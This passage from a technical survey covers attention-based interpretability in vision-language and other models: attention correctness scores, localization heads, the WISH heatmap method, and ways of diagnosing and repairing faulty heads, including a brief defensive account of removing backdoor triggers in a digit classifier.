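Images also offer a known correspondence, between words and regions of the image. When a captioning model writes "horse", a person can outline the horse, and an analyst can measure how much of the model's attention fell inside the outline. Researchers applied this test first to recurrent captioning models and later to vision-language models with a thousand or more heads. It resembles the word-alignment test for translation, but an object covers many image patches, so the score has to measure overlap.

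### Captions judged by eye

*Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu et al., 2015) adapted the attention mechanism of early neural translation to images. An image network turns the picture into a grid of vectors, and a recurrent decoder writes the caption one word at a time. Before each word, the decoder receives an attention-weighted average of these vectors. A second version, "hard" attention, uses the weights as probabilities to sample a single grid position.

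The evidence for the maps was a set of examples in which the highlighted region matched an underlined word in the caption. Xu and colleagues also printed mistakes, such as "A woman holding a clock in her hand", and suggested that the maps give some intuition about what the model saw. A few selected pictures can't show how often attention falls on the right object. A penalty in the training objective also influenced the maps by encouraging the model to attend to every part of the picture over the course of a caption, and it may account for some of the movement of attention from word to word.

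### Attention correctness

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2016), in *Attention Correctness in Neural Image Captioning*, replaced judgement by eye with a number. They used Flickr30k Entities, a dataset in which annotators drew boxes around the things that captions mention. If $R_t$ is the marked region for word $t$, its attention correctness is the total attention weight inside that region:

$$\text{AC}(t) = \sum_{j \in R_t} a_{tj}$$

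In the paper's illustration, four grid cells inside the box have weights of 0.12, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.12, which add up to a score of 0.54. A phrase gets the score of its highest-scoring word, because a word like "of" in "a group of people" isn't expected to match any part of the image.

How good a score is depends on the size of the box, so the baseline is a model that attends equally to the whole image, whose score is the box's share of the area. A score of 0.54 is good if the box covers a tenth of the picture but poor if it covers two thirds. Liu and colleagues tested the model of Xu and colleagues in two ways. First they forced it to produce captions that people had written. Then they let it write its own and scored only the noun phrases that also appeared in a human caption, of which there were about 900.

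| Captions written by | Uniform attention | Ordinary model | Model trained on the boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.321 | 0.384 | 0.433 |
| The model | 0.40 | 0.520 | 0.579 |

The ordinary model did better than uniform attention, but even for its own words, almost half of its attention fell outside the box. Small objects are the most informative because a large box will contain some attention by chance. The ordinary model scored 0.248 against a baseline of 0.120 for the smallest third of the boxes, and 0.812 against 0.736 for the largest third.

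The last column comes from a model that Liu and colleagues trained with an extra loss, similar to the one later used to train translation heads to follow word alignments. The loss is lowest when the model spreads its attention evenly over the marked box and puts none elsewhere. COCO is a larger dataset with outlines of labelled objects, but it doesn't link them to the captions, so they matched each noun to every object class with a similar enough word vector and gave closer matches more weight. This linked "kitchen" to objects such as "spoon" and "oven", so they trained the model to attend to the whole picture for words that name a scene.

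Supervision improved the captions slightly. BLEU-4, which measures overlap with human captions, rose from 20.1 to 21.0 on Flickr30k and from 26.9 to 27.6 on COCO. Captions in the top third of the test set by attention correctness scored 28.1, compared with 25.4 in the bottom third. This is weak evidence that better attention produces better captions, because a picture with one large object gets a high attention score almost automatically and may also be easier to describe. The gain from supervision is stronger evidence, although the boxes and outlines also gave the supervised model information about objects that the ordinary model never had.

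Attention can also improve without box annotations. The model in *Areas of Attention for Image Captioning* (Pedersoli, Lucas and colleagues, 2016) scores every pairing of a word with an image region, so it learns from captions alone which words go with which regions. Trained on Flickr30k, it reached an attention correctness of 0.402 on human captions and 0.611 on captions it generated. The second score is higher than that of Liu's supervised model, but the two models wrote different captions, so their scores cover different phrases.

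### Comparing attention with where people look

A bounding box shows where an object is, but not which parts of a picture someone needs to see to answer a question about it. In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) collected this information by giving participants a blurred picture, a question and its correct answer. Participants used the mouse to sharpen only the regions another person would need to answer the question. They sharpened the floor for "What type is the surface?" and the player and the racket for "Which game is being played?"

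A second group then answered the questions from the partly sharpened pictures. They were right 78.7 percent of the time, compared with 80.0 percent for the original pictures, so the sharpened regions contained nearly everything needed to answer them. Giving the first group the answer had helped, because without it a participant counting players might sharpen two, answer "two" and never find the third.

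Das and colleagues reduced all maps to 14 by 14 cells, ranked the cells and correlated the rankings. They compared two question-answering models with a saliency model, which does not take the question as input and predicts where people look when they view a picture freely.

| Map compared with the human maps | All questions | Without centre bias |
|---|---|---|
| Another person's map | 0.623 | not given |
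| Saliency model | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Hierarchical Co-Attention, question level | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Stacked Attention Network | 0.249 | 0.038 |

In the first column, both question-answering models do worse than the saliency model, which ignores the question, because people photograph things in the middle of the frame and then ask about them. The saliency maps correlated at 0.877 with a map that is brightest at the centre, and the human maps at 0.458. Das and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison without the human maps that correlated positively with the centre. The saliency model's advantage disappeared, and both attention models stayed just above zero. Any comparison with human attention needs a centre map as a baseline, just as attention correctness needs a uniform one.

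These maps record deliberate mouse strokes by people who knew the answer, not their gaze. They also don't define the only correct place to look, because, as Das and colleagues point out, any larger region that contains the cat is also enough to identify the animal.

### Attention sinks in images

Early captioning models had one attention map per word. The vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024, and averaging them gives a sparse, noisy picture. One cause is the visual attention sink, which *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes. In the paper's examples, the model attends to the objects a word names and also to a few unrelated background patches, which are in the same places whether the word is "knife" or "cup".

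The vectors at these patches have extreme values in a few fixed entries. In LLaVA-1.5-7B these are entries 1415 and 2533, the same ones that are extreme at the start marker of Llama 2, the language model it is built on. To find sinks, Kang and colleagues divide the larger of these entries by the root mean square of the whole vector $x$, which has $D$ entries:

$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in \{1415,\, 2533\}} \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{k} x_k^2}}$$

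A token counts as a sink if $\phi$ is at least 20, meaning that the square of this one entry is at least 400 times the average. Among patches with high attention weights, the $\phi$ values fell into two clearly separate groups, with the relevant patches in the lower one.

Removing the visual sink tokens left the model's performance essentially unchanged, even though they had received a lot of attention. In this model, they behave like the nearly empty sinks in text, but this isn't true of every vision-language model. An analyst without access to the hidden states can spot many sinks by plotting the attention maps of two unrelated words, because a patch that is bright in both probably has nothing to do with either word.

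### Localization heads

The same team looked for individual heads that do point to the right object. *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) calls them localization heads. The search uses 1,000 pictures, each with a phrase that describes one object, and records attention from the last token of the phrase to the image. It has three steps:

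1. Add up each head's attention weights on the image and average the sums over all the pictures. Keep the heads above a threshold, which was 0.24 for LLaVA-1.5-7B.
2. For each picture, mark the cells where a head's attention is above its mean and group neighbouring cells into clusters. Calculate the spatial entropy, which is low when most of the marked cells form one cluster.
3. Count how often each head is among the ten with the lowest entropy, and rank the heads by this count.

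If cluster $i$ contains a share $p_i$ of the marked cells, the spatial entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

$H$ is 0 when all the marked cells are in one cluster, and 1.04 when half are in one cluster and a quarter are in each of two others.

The search never uses the object's true position. Kang and colleagues used human-drawn outlines only afterwards, to check the ranking. The attention of higher-ranked heads overlapped more with the described object, with a rank correlation above 0.7 in every model. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the top two were heads 24 and 13 of layer 14.

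The attention maps of three heads are enough to locate an object. The method smooths the maps, adds them together, keeps the cells above a cut-off and draws a rectangle around them. To get an exact outline, it passes the rectangle to the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a separate program that traces the object inside a box. The table gives results on the validation set of RefCOCO, a standard collection of described objects. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half the area that the two cover together. The score for outlines is the ratio of overlap to combined area over the whole dataset, given as a percentage.

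| Method | Correct boxes (percent) | Outline overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method without training | 65.0 | 35.2 |
| Three heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B | 86.5 | 74.2 |
| Three heads of LLaVA-1.5-13B | 87.2 | 76.1 |
| 13B models fine-tuned for the task (Shikra for boxes, LISA for outlines) | 87.8 | 73.4 |
| Best fine-tuned model in the comparison | 92.8 | 83.6 |

An unmodified model's attention therefore locates objects about as well as some models trained to do so. The outline scores are partly due to SAM, but the box scores don't depend on it.

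The choice of heads strongly affected accuracy. With LLaVA-1.5-13B, selecting heads by total attention on the image alone gave 23.9 percent correct boxes, and selecting by spatial entropy alone gave 31.3 percent. Applying both criteria separately to each picture gave 67.4 percent. This method still makes errors because a head can form a neat cluster in the wrong place. Counting selections over many pictures removes heads that do this only occasionally. Across ten models, the average outline score rose from 64.5 with one head to 67.1 with three, then fell to 58.9 with five.

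Attention maps can also help explain a failure. When Kang and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-13B for the third banana from the right, a localization head attended to both the third and the fourth, which suggests that the model recognised the bananas but had trouble with the exact position.

### Choosing heads for each word

Localization heads are a fixed set, selected by where they attend. *WISH*, from November 2026, selects a new set for every generated word, according to how much the word depends on what each head reads from the image. The exact way to measure this is attention knockout. For a head $h$ and a set of image tokens $R$, the knockout score is the fall in the score $o$ of word $y$ when the head can't attend to $R$:

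$$\Delta_h(R) = o(y) - o_{\setminus h,R}(y)$$

WISH measures $o$ immediately after the head's own layer. It converts the residual stream at that point into token scores as if it were the final layer's output, a technique known as the logit lens.

Doing this for every head and every word would require a great many recomputations, so WISH estimates the result from gradients. Let $a_j$ be the head's attention weight on token $j$ and $g_j$ the gradient of $o$ with respect to that weight. Blocking $R$ removes its weights, and softmax scales up all the others by the same factor. To first order, the change in $o$ is

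$$\Delta_h(R) \approx \frac{\sum_{j \in R} a_j\,(g_j - \bar g)}{1 - \sum_{j \in R} a_j}, \qquad \bar g = \sum_k a_k\, g_k$$

The average $\bar g$ covers all tokens, including text. Subtracting it accounts for the attention that moves to other tokens when some are blocked, and the denominator accounts for the rescaling. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, a head helps to produce the word "sheep" and the average gradient is 1.6.

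| | Patch on the sheep | Patch of grass | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Gradient | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Weight × (gradient − 1.6) | 0.56 | −0.32 | −0.24 |

Blocking both patches gives (0.56 − 0.32)/(1 − 0.6), or 0.6. But a head's strong evidence for the word on the object and strong evidence against it in the background could cancel out, leaving a score near zero. WISH therefore counts only the image tokens with a positive entry in the last row, which raises the score in this example to 0.56/(1 − 0.4), or 0.93.

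In all six models tested, the median rank correlation between the estimated and exact scores was above 0.999. For large batches of words, the estimate was 11 to 13 times faster to compute.

To decide how many heads to keep, WISH sorts their scores from highest to lowest. The curve usually drops steeply and then flattens, and WISH cuts it at the knee, the point furthest below a straight line between the curve's two ends. When LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote "sheep" in one caption, WISH kept 71 of the model's 1,024 heads. The average number kept ranged from 57 to 100, depending on the model and the dataset.

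WISH builds the heatmap from each selected head's positive gradients on the image tokens. It replaces every value with the median of its 3-by-3 neighbourhood to remove isolated bright spots, combines the heads with a weighted median that gives higher-ranked heads more influence, and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. The heatmap shows where extra attention would raise the word's score, which is not always where the heads attended. Because of the rescaling, brightness can't be compared between words.

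### Results across six models

The evaluation covered LLaVA-1.5, BakLLaVA, Qwen3-VL, GLM-4.6V-Flash and two versions of LLaVA-OneVision, each with about 7 to 9 billion parameters. The main competitors were TAM, which builds its maps from the final layer's image tokens, and DEX-AR, which combines gradients from all heads.

- **Overlap with the object:** On PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with outlined objects, WISH's maps overlapped the named object more than those of six other methods in every model, by 1.1 to 10.3 percentage points. On COCO, WISH led in five of the six.
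- **Hiding and revealing pixels:** One test hides the brightest regions of the map and measures how much less probable the word becomes. Another starts from a blurred image and restores those regions first. WISH beat both TAM and DEX-AR in 40 of 48 comparisons.
- **Blocking the heads:** When the selected heads could not attend to the image, the log-probability of the word fell by 0.21 to 0.88 nats on PASCAL VOC and by 0.53 to 1.75 nats on COCO. In the most extreme case, the word kept about 17 percent of its original probability. Random sets of the same size changed it by at most 0.04 nats.

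The blocking result partly follows from how the heads were chosen, since WISH selects them by their estimated knockout effect. It isn't completely circular, because WISH scores each head separately at its own layer, while the test blocks all the selected heads together and measures the final output. The comparison with random heads is weakened because those heads were not matched by layer.

The brightest spot in WISH's maps is an unreliable guide to the named object's location in newer models. On 150 photographs, that spot was inside the object for 76 percent of words in LLaVA-1.5 and 83 percent in BakLLaVA, but for only 22 to 39 percent in the four newer models. With EAGLE, which searches for the important regions by repeatedly hiding parts of the image, the brightest spot was inside the object for 68 to 85 percent of words across the six models. However, EAGLE needed about 4,100 runs of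 the model per word and took at least 2,600 times as long as WISH, and its maps covered less of the object than WISH's did.

### Why "a" can highlight a horse

In a caption about a woman in a green vest leading a horse, WISH's map for the opening "A" highlights the woman, and its map for the "a" before "horse" highlights the horse. In both cases, the model had not yet written the noun. *WISH* calls this look-ahead grounding and measures it on 2,984 nouns from captions that introduce at least two objects. The words before the nouns include articles, prepositions, conjunctions and numerals.

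The first measure hides the region that a function word highlights and records how much less probable its noun becomes. It then does the same with the regions that the caption's other function words highlight, and subtracts their average effect on that noun. A map that highlights the same patches for every word scores zero, so an attention sink can't produce a positive result. WISH scored 0.52 nats, the next best method scored 0.35, and all seven methods scored above zero. Hiding these regions also made the function words themselves less probable.

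The second measure compares how much a function word's map overlaps its own object with how much it overlaps the other objects in the caption. WISH's maps overlapped the right object by an average of 2.7 percentage points more than the others. The difference is small, so many individual maps must be less clear than the one for the horse.

Look-ahead grounding makes sense, because the choice between "a", "three" and "on" depends on what comes next. The early translation model in the section on word alignments similarly attended to "man" while writing "l'", whose form depends on the noun. But look-ahead grounding conflicts with a common assumption in evaluation, that function words have no visual evidence. TAM's developers relied on this assumption when they introduced a metric that penalises any function-word map that highlights part of the image. Under that metric, an accurate map of what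 the model used for "a" would count as an error, and a method could improve its score by producing blank maps. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by scoring only noun phrases, but their supervised training gave the model no guidance for words such as "a". A fairer test would check whether a function word's map points to the object that follows, as the two measures above do.

### Overlap, hiding and blocking measure different things

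Researchers often treat any of three results as evidence that a model "looked at" an object: a map built from its attention heads overlaps a human-drawn outline of the object, hiding the region changes the output, or blocking the heads changes the output. *WISH* compares several ways of choosing heads on all three, showing how far they can diverge. The first two columns of results use maps built from the top 64 heads under each criterion. The last column shows the effect on PASCAL VOC of blocking the chosen heads from the image, as a percentage of the effect of blocking WISH's heads. The number of heads blocked for each word is the same in every case.

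| Heads selected by | Overlap with the outline | Effect of hiding the region | Effect of blocking the heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| WISH score | 36.7 | 2.19 | 100 |
| DEX-AR weight | 30.3 | 1.89 | 69 |
| Gradients concentrated inside the human outline | 41.3 | 2.07 | at most 37 |
| Total attention on the image | 18.8 | 1.45 | at most 37 |
| Total attention inside the human outline | 16.7 | 1.31 | at most 37 |
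| Random choice | 17.5 | 1.03 | close to 0 |

Heads selected with the help of the human outline gave the best overlap, but blocking them had at most slightly more than a third of the effect. Heads with the most attention inside the outline produced maps no better than random heads did. This seems to contradict the success of localization heads, but Kang and colleagues also required compact clusters that recur across many pictures. They also plotted attention weights, whereas these maps plot gradients.

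Overlap measures how closely attention matches a person's judgment of which region is relevant. It is the right measure for drawing a box, but it doesn't show that the model used the information in that region. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes cases where attention is on the correct region but the text gives the object the wrong attribute.

Hiding a region of the picture shows whether the output depends on it through any route in the model, but doesn't identify the heads involved. A grey patch can also remove context or make the picture look unnatural, so hiding random regions is a necessary control.

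Blocking a head tests only that head's access to the image. If other heads have already copied the information into the text tokens, the object may be essential even though the head is not, as with the gaze heads in an earlier section. The results also depend on where researchers measure the effect. When they ranked heads by the exact change in the model's final output instead of the score after each head's own layer, the overlap of the resulting maps fell by 7.8 to 16.1 points, depending on which image tokens they blocked. The heads that most affect the final output may therefore not be the ones that best show where the evidence is.

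Overlap is also limited for debugging because nobody can outline an object that isn't in the picture. LLaVA-1.5 described "a pie tin with a knife in it" when the tin contained scissors. WISH's map for "knife" fell on the scissors, so it located what the model had misidentified, but no overlap score could have been computed without a knife to outline.

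## Tracing a fault to particular heads and repairing it

When LLaVA-1.5 describes a knife that isn't in the picture, a heatmap can show which patches the model misread. To fix errors like this, a developer has to find the heads that contribute to them, change those heads, and make sure the change hasn't damaged anything else. The work resembles ordinary software debugging:

1. Reproduce the fault. Collect inputs on which the model fails, and similar ones on which it succeeds.
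2. Compare attention, or the heads' outputs, in the good and bad runs at the token where the error appears.
3. Shortlist the heads that differ most.
4. Intervene on the shortlisted heads, for example by ablation, and see whether the error becomes less likely.
5. Repair the heads by retraining them, rescaling their outputs or correcting their attention while the model runs.
6. Check for side effects on new inputs, and compare the result with the same repair applied to random heads.

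The published cases differ most in the last step, which often decides whether a repair is worth keeping.

### Collapsed heads in BLOOM

BLOOM is a family of open language models from 2022. Schallon (2026), in *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, measured how much attention each head in four BLOOM models gave to the first token. The values fell into two groups, one near 0 and the other above 0.8, so the exact cut-off for counting a head as collapsed hardly matters. With a cut-off of 0.5, between 31 and 44 percent of the heads in each model had collapsed onto the first token.

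BLOOM's position encoding, ALiBi, predicts which heads these are. It subtracts a penalty from each attention score that grows with distance, at a different rate for each head. If a layer has $H$ heads, numbered from 0, the score in head $h$ becomes

$$\tilde{s}_{ij} = s_{ij} - m_h\,(i-j), \qquad m_h = 2^{-8(h+1)/H}$$

In a model with 16 heads per layer, the slope $m_h$ falls from 0.71 for head 0 to 0.0039 for head 15. Most of the collapsed heads were numbered 9 to 15 in the 16-head models and 20 or 21 to 30 in the 32-head models. In all four models, the affected range begins at a slope of 0.02 to 0.03.

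By the formula, these slopes are the gentlest, although Schallon calls them the steepest and blames the collapse on their distance penalties. The high-numbered heads may instead have collapsed because they are the ones that can still attend to the first token from far away. For a token 100 positions after the first one, head 0 has a penalty of 71, which makes a sink on the first token practically impossible. Head 15 has a penalty of 0.39, which reduces the first token's weight relative to a nearby token's by only a third.

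A high first-token share isn't necessarily a fault, since nearly all the heads in Llama 3 8B have a sink by a looser definition. Schallon cites other work in which removing such heads from newer models barely affected accuracy. Researchers usually conclude that the heads are redundant, but Schallon argues that they are unused capacity. Removing them should do little harm under either view, so the test is whether reviving them improves the model.

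Schallon tried this on BLOOM-1b7, which has 384 heads. He gave the collapsed heads new random query, key and value matrices and set their output projections to zero, so that they contributed nothing at first. He then trained only these heads. Two rounds of this raised the number of healthy heads from 242 to 379. Training the collapsed heads without resetting them first restored none of them, even after 15 passes through the text.

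The attention patterns recovered, but the model's predictions mostly didn't improve. The table gives perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. C4 is a large collection of web pages.

| Model | New C4 texts | 12 varied prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.42 | 21.45 |
| Repaired with C4 text | 29.30 | 29.59 |
| Repaired with Schallon's own text collection | 74.11 | 28.76 |

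Both repaired models did worse on the varied prompts, which included code and several languages. Schallon attributes this to the models specialising in the small amount of training text. The improvement on C4 doesn't show that the revived heads helped, because almost any training on C4 should make a model better at predicting C4. A fairer control would train the same number of healthy heads on the same text.

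One of Schallon's own experiments makes such a control more important. He also restarted 18 heads in another position, 14 of which were healthy. Perplexity on the training text briefly fell to 12.70, compared with 15.13 after the first round of repairs, which covered only collapsed heads, and 16.99 for the original model. Restarting heads can therefore lower training perplexity even when most of the additional heads were healthy.

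The repair also had side effects. All heads share the residual stream, so changing some altered the input to others. The first-token share of about 76 of 200 untouched heads changed by more than 0.05, and two healthy heads collapsed after the first round. The model trained on Schallon's own collection sometimes answered French prompts with Python code.

### Imagined objects in LLaVA's captions

Unlike BLOOM's collapsed heads, which were visible on any text, object hallucination appears only at certain words, so the good and bad runs can come from the same caption. Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026), in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 200 COCO images and used the dataset's object labels to separate real objects from hallucinated ones. They ranked the model's 1,024 heads by how much less attention each gave to the image at hallucinated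 objects than at real ones.

They then ablated heads one at a time and measured the change in the log-probability of the imagined word. This screen included heads outside the shortlist, so a head could not qualify on its attention alone. They kept the 32 heads with the largest effects, spread over 19 layers, and tried two repairs.

The first repair trains a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, on the queries, keys and values of the 32 heads. Each training example pairs a caption written by a person with one from the model that mentions an object not in the image. The training rewards the model for preferring the human caption.

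The second leaves the weights alone and makes object words less likely whenever the 32 heads give little attention to the image. If $g$ is their average share of attention on the image, and $g$ is below 0.08, the score of every object word changes by

$$10\,(g - 0.08)$$

With $g = 0.03$, the score falls by 0.5, which cuts the word's odds relative to other words to about 61 percent of their previous value. The table gives the results on 400 new images.

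| Repair | Captions with an imagined object (percent) | Object mentions that are imagined (percent) | Average length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0 | 15.6 | 61.1 |
| Adapter | 26.5 | 10.4 | 27.6 |
| Attention rule | 31.0 | 14.1 | 62.1 |
| Both | 23.0 | 9.6 | 29.6 |

The combined repair made the captions less than half as long, and the share of real objects they mentioned fell from 78 to 70 percent. Shorter captions also have fewer chances to mention objects that aren't in the image. The human captions used in training were short, so the adapter probably learned to write shorter captions as well as more accurate ones.

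Sandhu and colleagues also capped caption length, which allows a fairer comparison. With a limit of 64 tokens, the original model wrote 49.5 words on average and mentioned an object that was not in the image in 28.0 percent of captions. With a limit of 128 tokens, the repaired model averaged 43.7 words and made this error in 21.5 percent. At roughly equal lengths, the improvement is 6.5 percentage points, less than half of the 14 points in the table. The attention rule alone also helped slightly without shortening the captions.

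To test whether the choice of heads mattered, the team trained the same adapter on 32 layer-matched random heads. On another 200 images, 10.0 percent of captions had an imagined object with the selected heads, compared with 40.0 percent with the random heads, which was no better than the unrepaired model. This is good evidence that the selection mattered, but the size of the advantage is uncertain because the team tested only one random set and the selected heads' adapter had scored 26.5 percent on the main test.

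The first ranking could also be misleading. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating*, point out that the image's share can rise simply because the scores of text tokens fell. They split each head's output into the part copied from image tokens and the part copied from text tokens. They then estimate how much the score of the current word would fall without each part, $\Delta_{\text{image}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{text}}$. The head's reliance on the image is

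$$\frac{|\Delta_{\text{image}}|}{|\Delta_{\text{image}}| + |\Delta_{\text{text}}|}$$

Suppose the model is about to write "oven" when describing an image of a kitchen without one. In one head, the image part lowers the word's score by 0.1 and the text part raises it by 0.4, so the head's reliance on the image is 0.1 out of 0.5, or 0.2. Cheng and colleagues weaken only the text part of heads like this, where the two parts conflict and the text part is stronger. This keeps the visual evidence, which an ordinary ablation would remove along with the text part. They report fewer hallucinations on five benchmarks, with little loss of general ability.

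### Heads that tip a reasoning step the wrong way

Long reasoning creates a different difficulty, because an analyst has to know where to look in an answer that may run to hundreds of tokens. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, gave language models tasks that need the same skill many times, such as multiplying long numbers or tracking a long list of actions. They looked for the first wrong token in each failed answer and found that a few kinds of mistake caused most failures. In one task with 50 actions, 78.6 percent of the errors came from recalling the wrong name.

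For each common mistake, they collected cases where the model got the critical token right and cases where it got the token wrong. They ablated all 784 heads in Qwen2.5-7B one at a time and measured the change in the probability of the model's original answer.

Ablating any of ten heads in the early layers reduced the probability of a wrong answer to almost nothing, but it did the same to right answers, so these heads seem to do basic processing that the model always needs. Without the good runs for comparison, they could have been mistaken for the cause of the fault. After Li and colleagues set them aside, few of the remaining heads supported both right and wrong answers. Ablating any one of four heads that supported wrong answers raised the average probability of the correct token by about 0.6.

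A single head can make so much difference because the correct answer is usually already present in the model. Many of the same late heads write the answer in good and bad runs, and in bad runs their outputs favour both the right token and the wrong one. Removing an earlier head can be enough to change the output to the right token.

To use this while a model is reasoning, the team kept a list of eight to ten suspect heads per model. When the model's next-token prediction is uncertain, a small classifier picks three heads from the list. The system ablates each in turn and takes a majority vote on the token. The table gives average accuracy over seven tasks, in percent. For the last column, the system was given the exact locations of the errors.

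| Model | No repair | Repair when the model is unsure | Repair at every known error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.7 | 48.5 | 61.3 |
| Phi-3 | 32.2 | 37.1 | 41.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.5 | 43.9 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5 | 82.1 | 86.1 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, the repair achieved only about a third of the gain possible with perfect error detection, so finding the moment to intervene is at least as much of a problem as finding the head. Accuracy fell on only one task, object counting with Llama 3, from 68.8 to 67.8 percent, and with 100 questions per task this could be chance. Llama 3 scored zero on multiplication with and without the repair, since removing a head can't bring out a correct answer that the model never computes.

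Zeroing a head in the first layer is a crude intervention, but two controls suggest that its benefit doesn't come only from disturbing the model, which might by itself change a wrong answer. Forbidding the model's first choice and sampling another token helped only slightly on one task and made results much worse on two others. Choosing heads at random also worked less well than choosing them with the classifier.

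### AtPatch: correcting attention at run time

An attacker can cause a fault deliberately. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image, to part of the training data, and the model learns to give any image with the trigger the label the attacker wants. *AtPatch* (Weng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 successful attacks on a vision transformer that recognises handwritten digits. The trigger received an average attention weight of 0.71. When the researchers set the attention on the trigger to zero, only 3 of the attacks still worked. When they did the same to other patches, one at a time, an average of 99.3 still worked.

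Their system, AtPatch, looks for such columns in the attention map. It first needs pairs of normal and faulty inputs. The defender usually doesn't know the trigger, so AtPatch searches for the smallest pattern that reliably switches the model's prediction to one class. It can also look for unfair decisions by changing only a protected attribute, such as gender, and keeping the cases where the prediction changes. A small neural network then learns from these pairs to recognise abnormal columns.

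When the network flags column $k$ on a new input, AtPatch replaces each weight in it with the average from normal inputs, $q_i$, and rescales the rest of the row:

$$\tilde{a}_{ik} = q_i, \qquad \tilde{a}_{ij} = a_{ij}\,\frac{1-q_i}{1-a_{ik}} \quad \text{for } j \neq k$$

Suppose a row has a weight of 0.7 on the trigger and 0.2 and 0.1 on two other patches. If the normal weight at the trigger's position is 0.1, the trigger's weight drops to 0.1 and the others triple to 0.6 and 0.3, so the row still sums to 1. Without this rescaling, 9.3 percent of predictions in one dataset still changed with a person's age, compared with 0.1 percent for the full method.

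Across nine combinations of image dataset and attack, repairing the heads reduced the attacks' average success rate from 98.8 to 0.5 percent, while accuracy on normal images stayed at 88.9 percent. Three methods that edit neurons left 7.6 to 9.5 percent of attacks working and lowered accuracy by at least 13 points. In seven fairness tests, repairing the heads reduced the share of predictions that changed with the protected attribute from 9.9 to 0.04 percent.

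AtPatch limited side effects because it leaves most normal inputs alone. In six of the harder setups, it wrongly flagged 2 to 10 percent of normal attention maps. Checking an input took 0.1 milliseconds and correcting one took 0.8, compared with 0.5 for running the model.

AtPatch averages attention across the heads in each layer before it checks for abnormal columns, so it identifies the suspicious part of the input but not the heads responsible. It also needs retraining when the trigger changes, and it detects only excessive attention. AtPatch would probably miss the models that Pruthi and colleagues trained to use gender while giving it almost no attention. It would probably also miss a model that infers gender from a person's occupation, because changing only the gender entry would not change that model's prediction.

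### A fault that only looked like an attention problem

Attention maps can also reveal a fault whose source is elsewhere. Meta's 2021 image model DINO had clean attention maps, and a program called LOST could use its features to find objects without labels. Its successor, DINOv2, was better at most tasks but worked poorly with LOST. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, compared the two models and found bright spots in DINOv2's attention maps, mostly on plain background.

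About 2 percent of the patches had vectors roughly ten times as long as the others. A simple classifier given one of these vectors identified the type of aircraft in a picture 79.1 percent of the time, compared with 17.1 percent for a vector from an ordinary patch. But the long vectors contained less information about their patches' positions and pixels. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model was reusing uninformative patches to store information about the whole image.

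They therefore added a few extra tokens, called registers, to the input to give the model somewhere else to store it. They trained the model from scratch with the registers and discarded them at the model's output. The spots disappeared. On one set of photographs, LOST's score rose from 35.3 to 55.4 with DINOv2 and from 11.7 to 27.1 with DeiT-III. With OpenCLIP it fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1, so cleaner maps didn't always make objects easier to find.

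Jiang, Dravid and colleagues later located the source in one OpenCLIP model (*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, 2025). The long vectors first appeared after the feed-forward network in layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons were unusually active at those patches. The heads began to attend to the patches only afterwards, so an analyst who shortlisted heads by that attention would have found heads that were responding to the fault rather than causing it.

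Switching the neurons off reduced the model's accuracy by about 20 percent, because the model needed what they stored. Jiang and colleagues instead moved the neurons' activity to an extra, untrained token. This cleaned up the maps without retraining, and accuracy stayed at 71.3 percent.

Nobody has fully explained why the long vectors develop. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that registers clean up DINOv2's attention maps, but also found long vectors in small models, although the original explanation had linked them to large ones. In one version of DINOv2, some bright spots in the attention map did not correspond to long vectors. According to *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026), researchers still know little about what the long vectors represent.

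### Objects missing from generated images

Image generators have the opposite problem to LLaVA's. They may draw only a car when asked for a car and a book. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (Baek, Lew and colleagues, 2026) studies this in FLUX.1-Dev, which turns random noise into a picture in 30 steps. Text and image tokens attend to each other throughout, so the vector for "book" can contain information about whether a book has appeared yet.

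For each of the model's 1,368 heads, the team trained a simple classifier to predict from the key vector of an object's word whether the object would be missing from the finished picture. The best head's classifier was 91 percent accurate, and those of the top 300 heads all exceeded 80 percent. To repair the fault, the team shifted the keys of these 300 heads towards the pattern for a missing object during the first 15 steps, on the theory that a stronger signal of absence would make the model draw the object. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which FLUX drew the requested objects.

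| Change to the keys | Two objects | Six objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 18 |
| Top 300 heads, towards "missing" | 92 | 40 |
| Top 300 heads, towards "present" | 72 | 2 |
| Top 300 heads, random direction | 84 | 30 |
| 300 random heads, towards "missing" | 82 | 17 |
| All heads, towards "missing" | 90 | 32 |

The choice of heads matters, since shifting random heads did almost nothing. The direction of the shift matters too, but for six objects a random shift to the same heads produced more than half of the gain. Some of the improvement may therefore come from disturbing these heads in any way. In a more specific test, Baek and colleagues took 100 pictures with a missing object. Shifting the keys of the missing object's word made the object appear in 70 of them, while shifting the keys of a word for an object already in the picture made the missing one appear in only 14. As a side effect,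 the repaired model sometimes draws more copies of an object than the prompt asked for.

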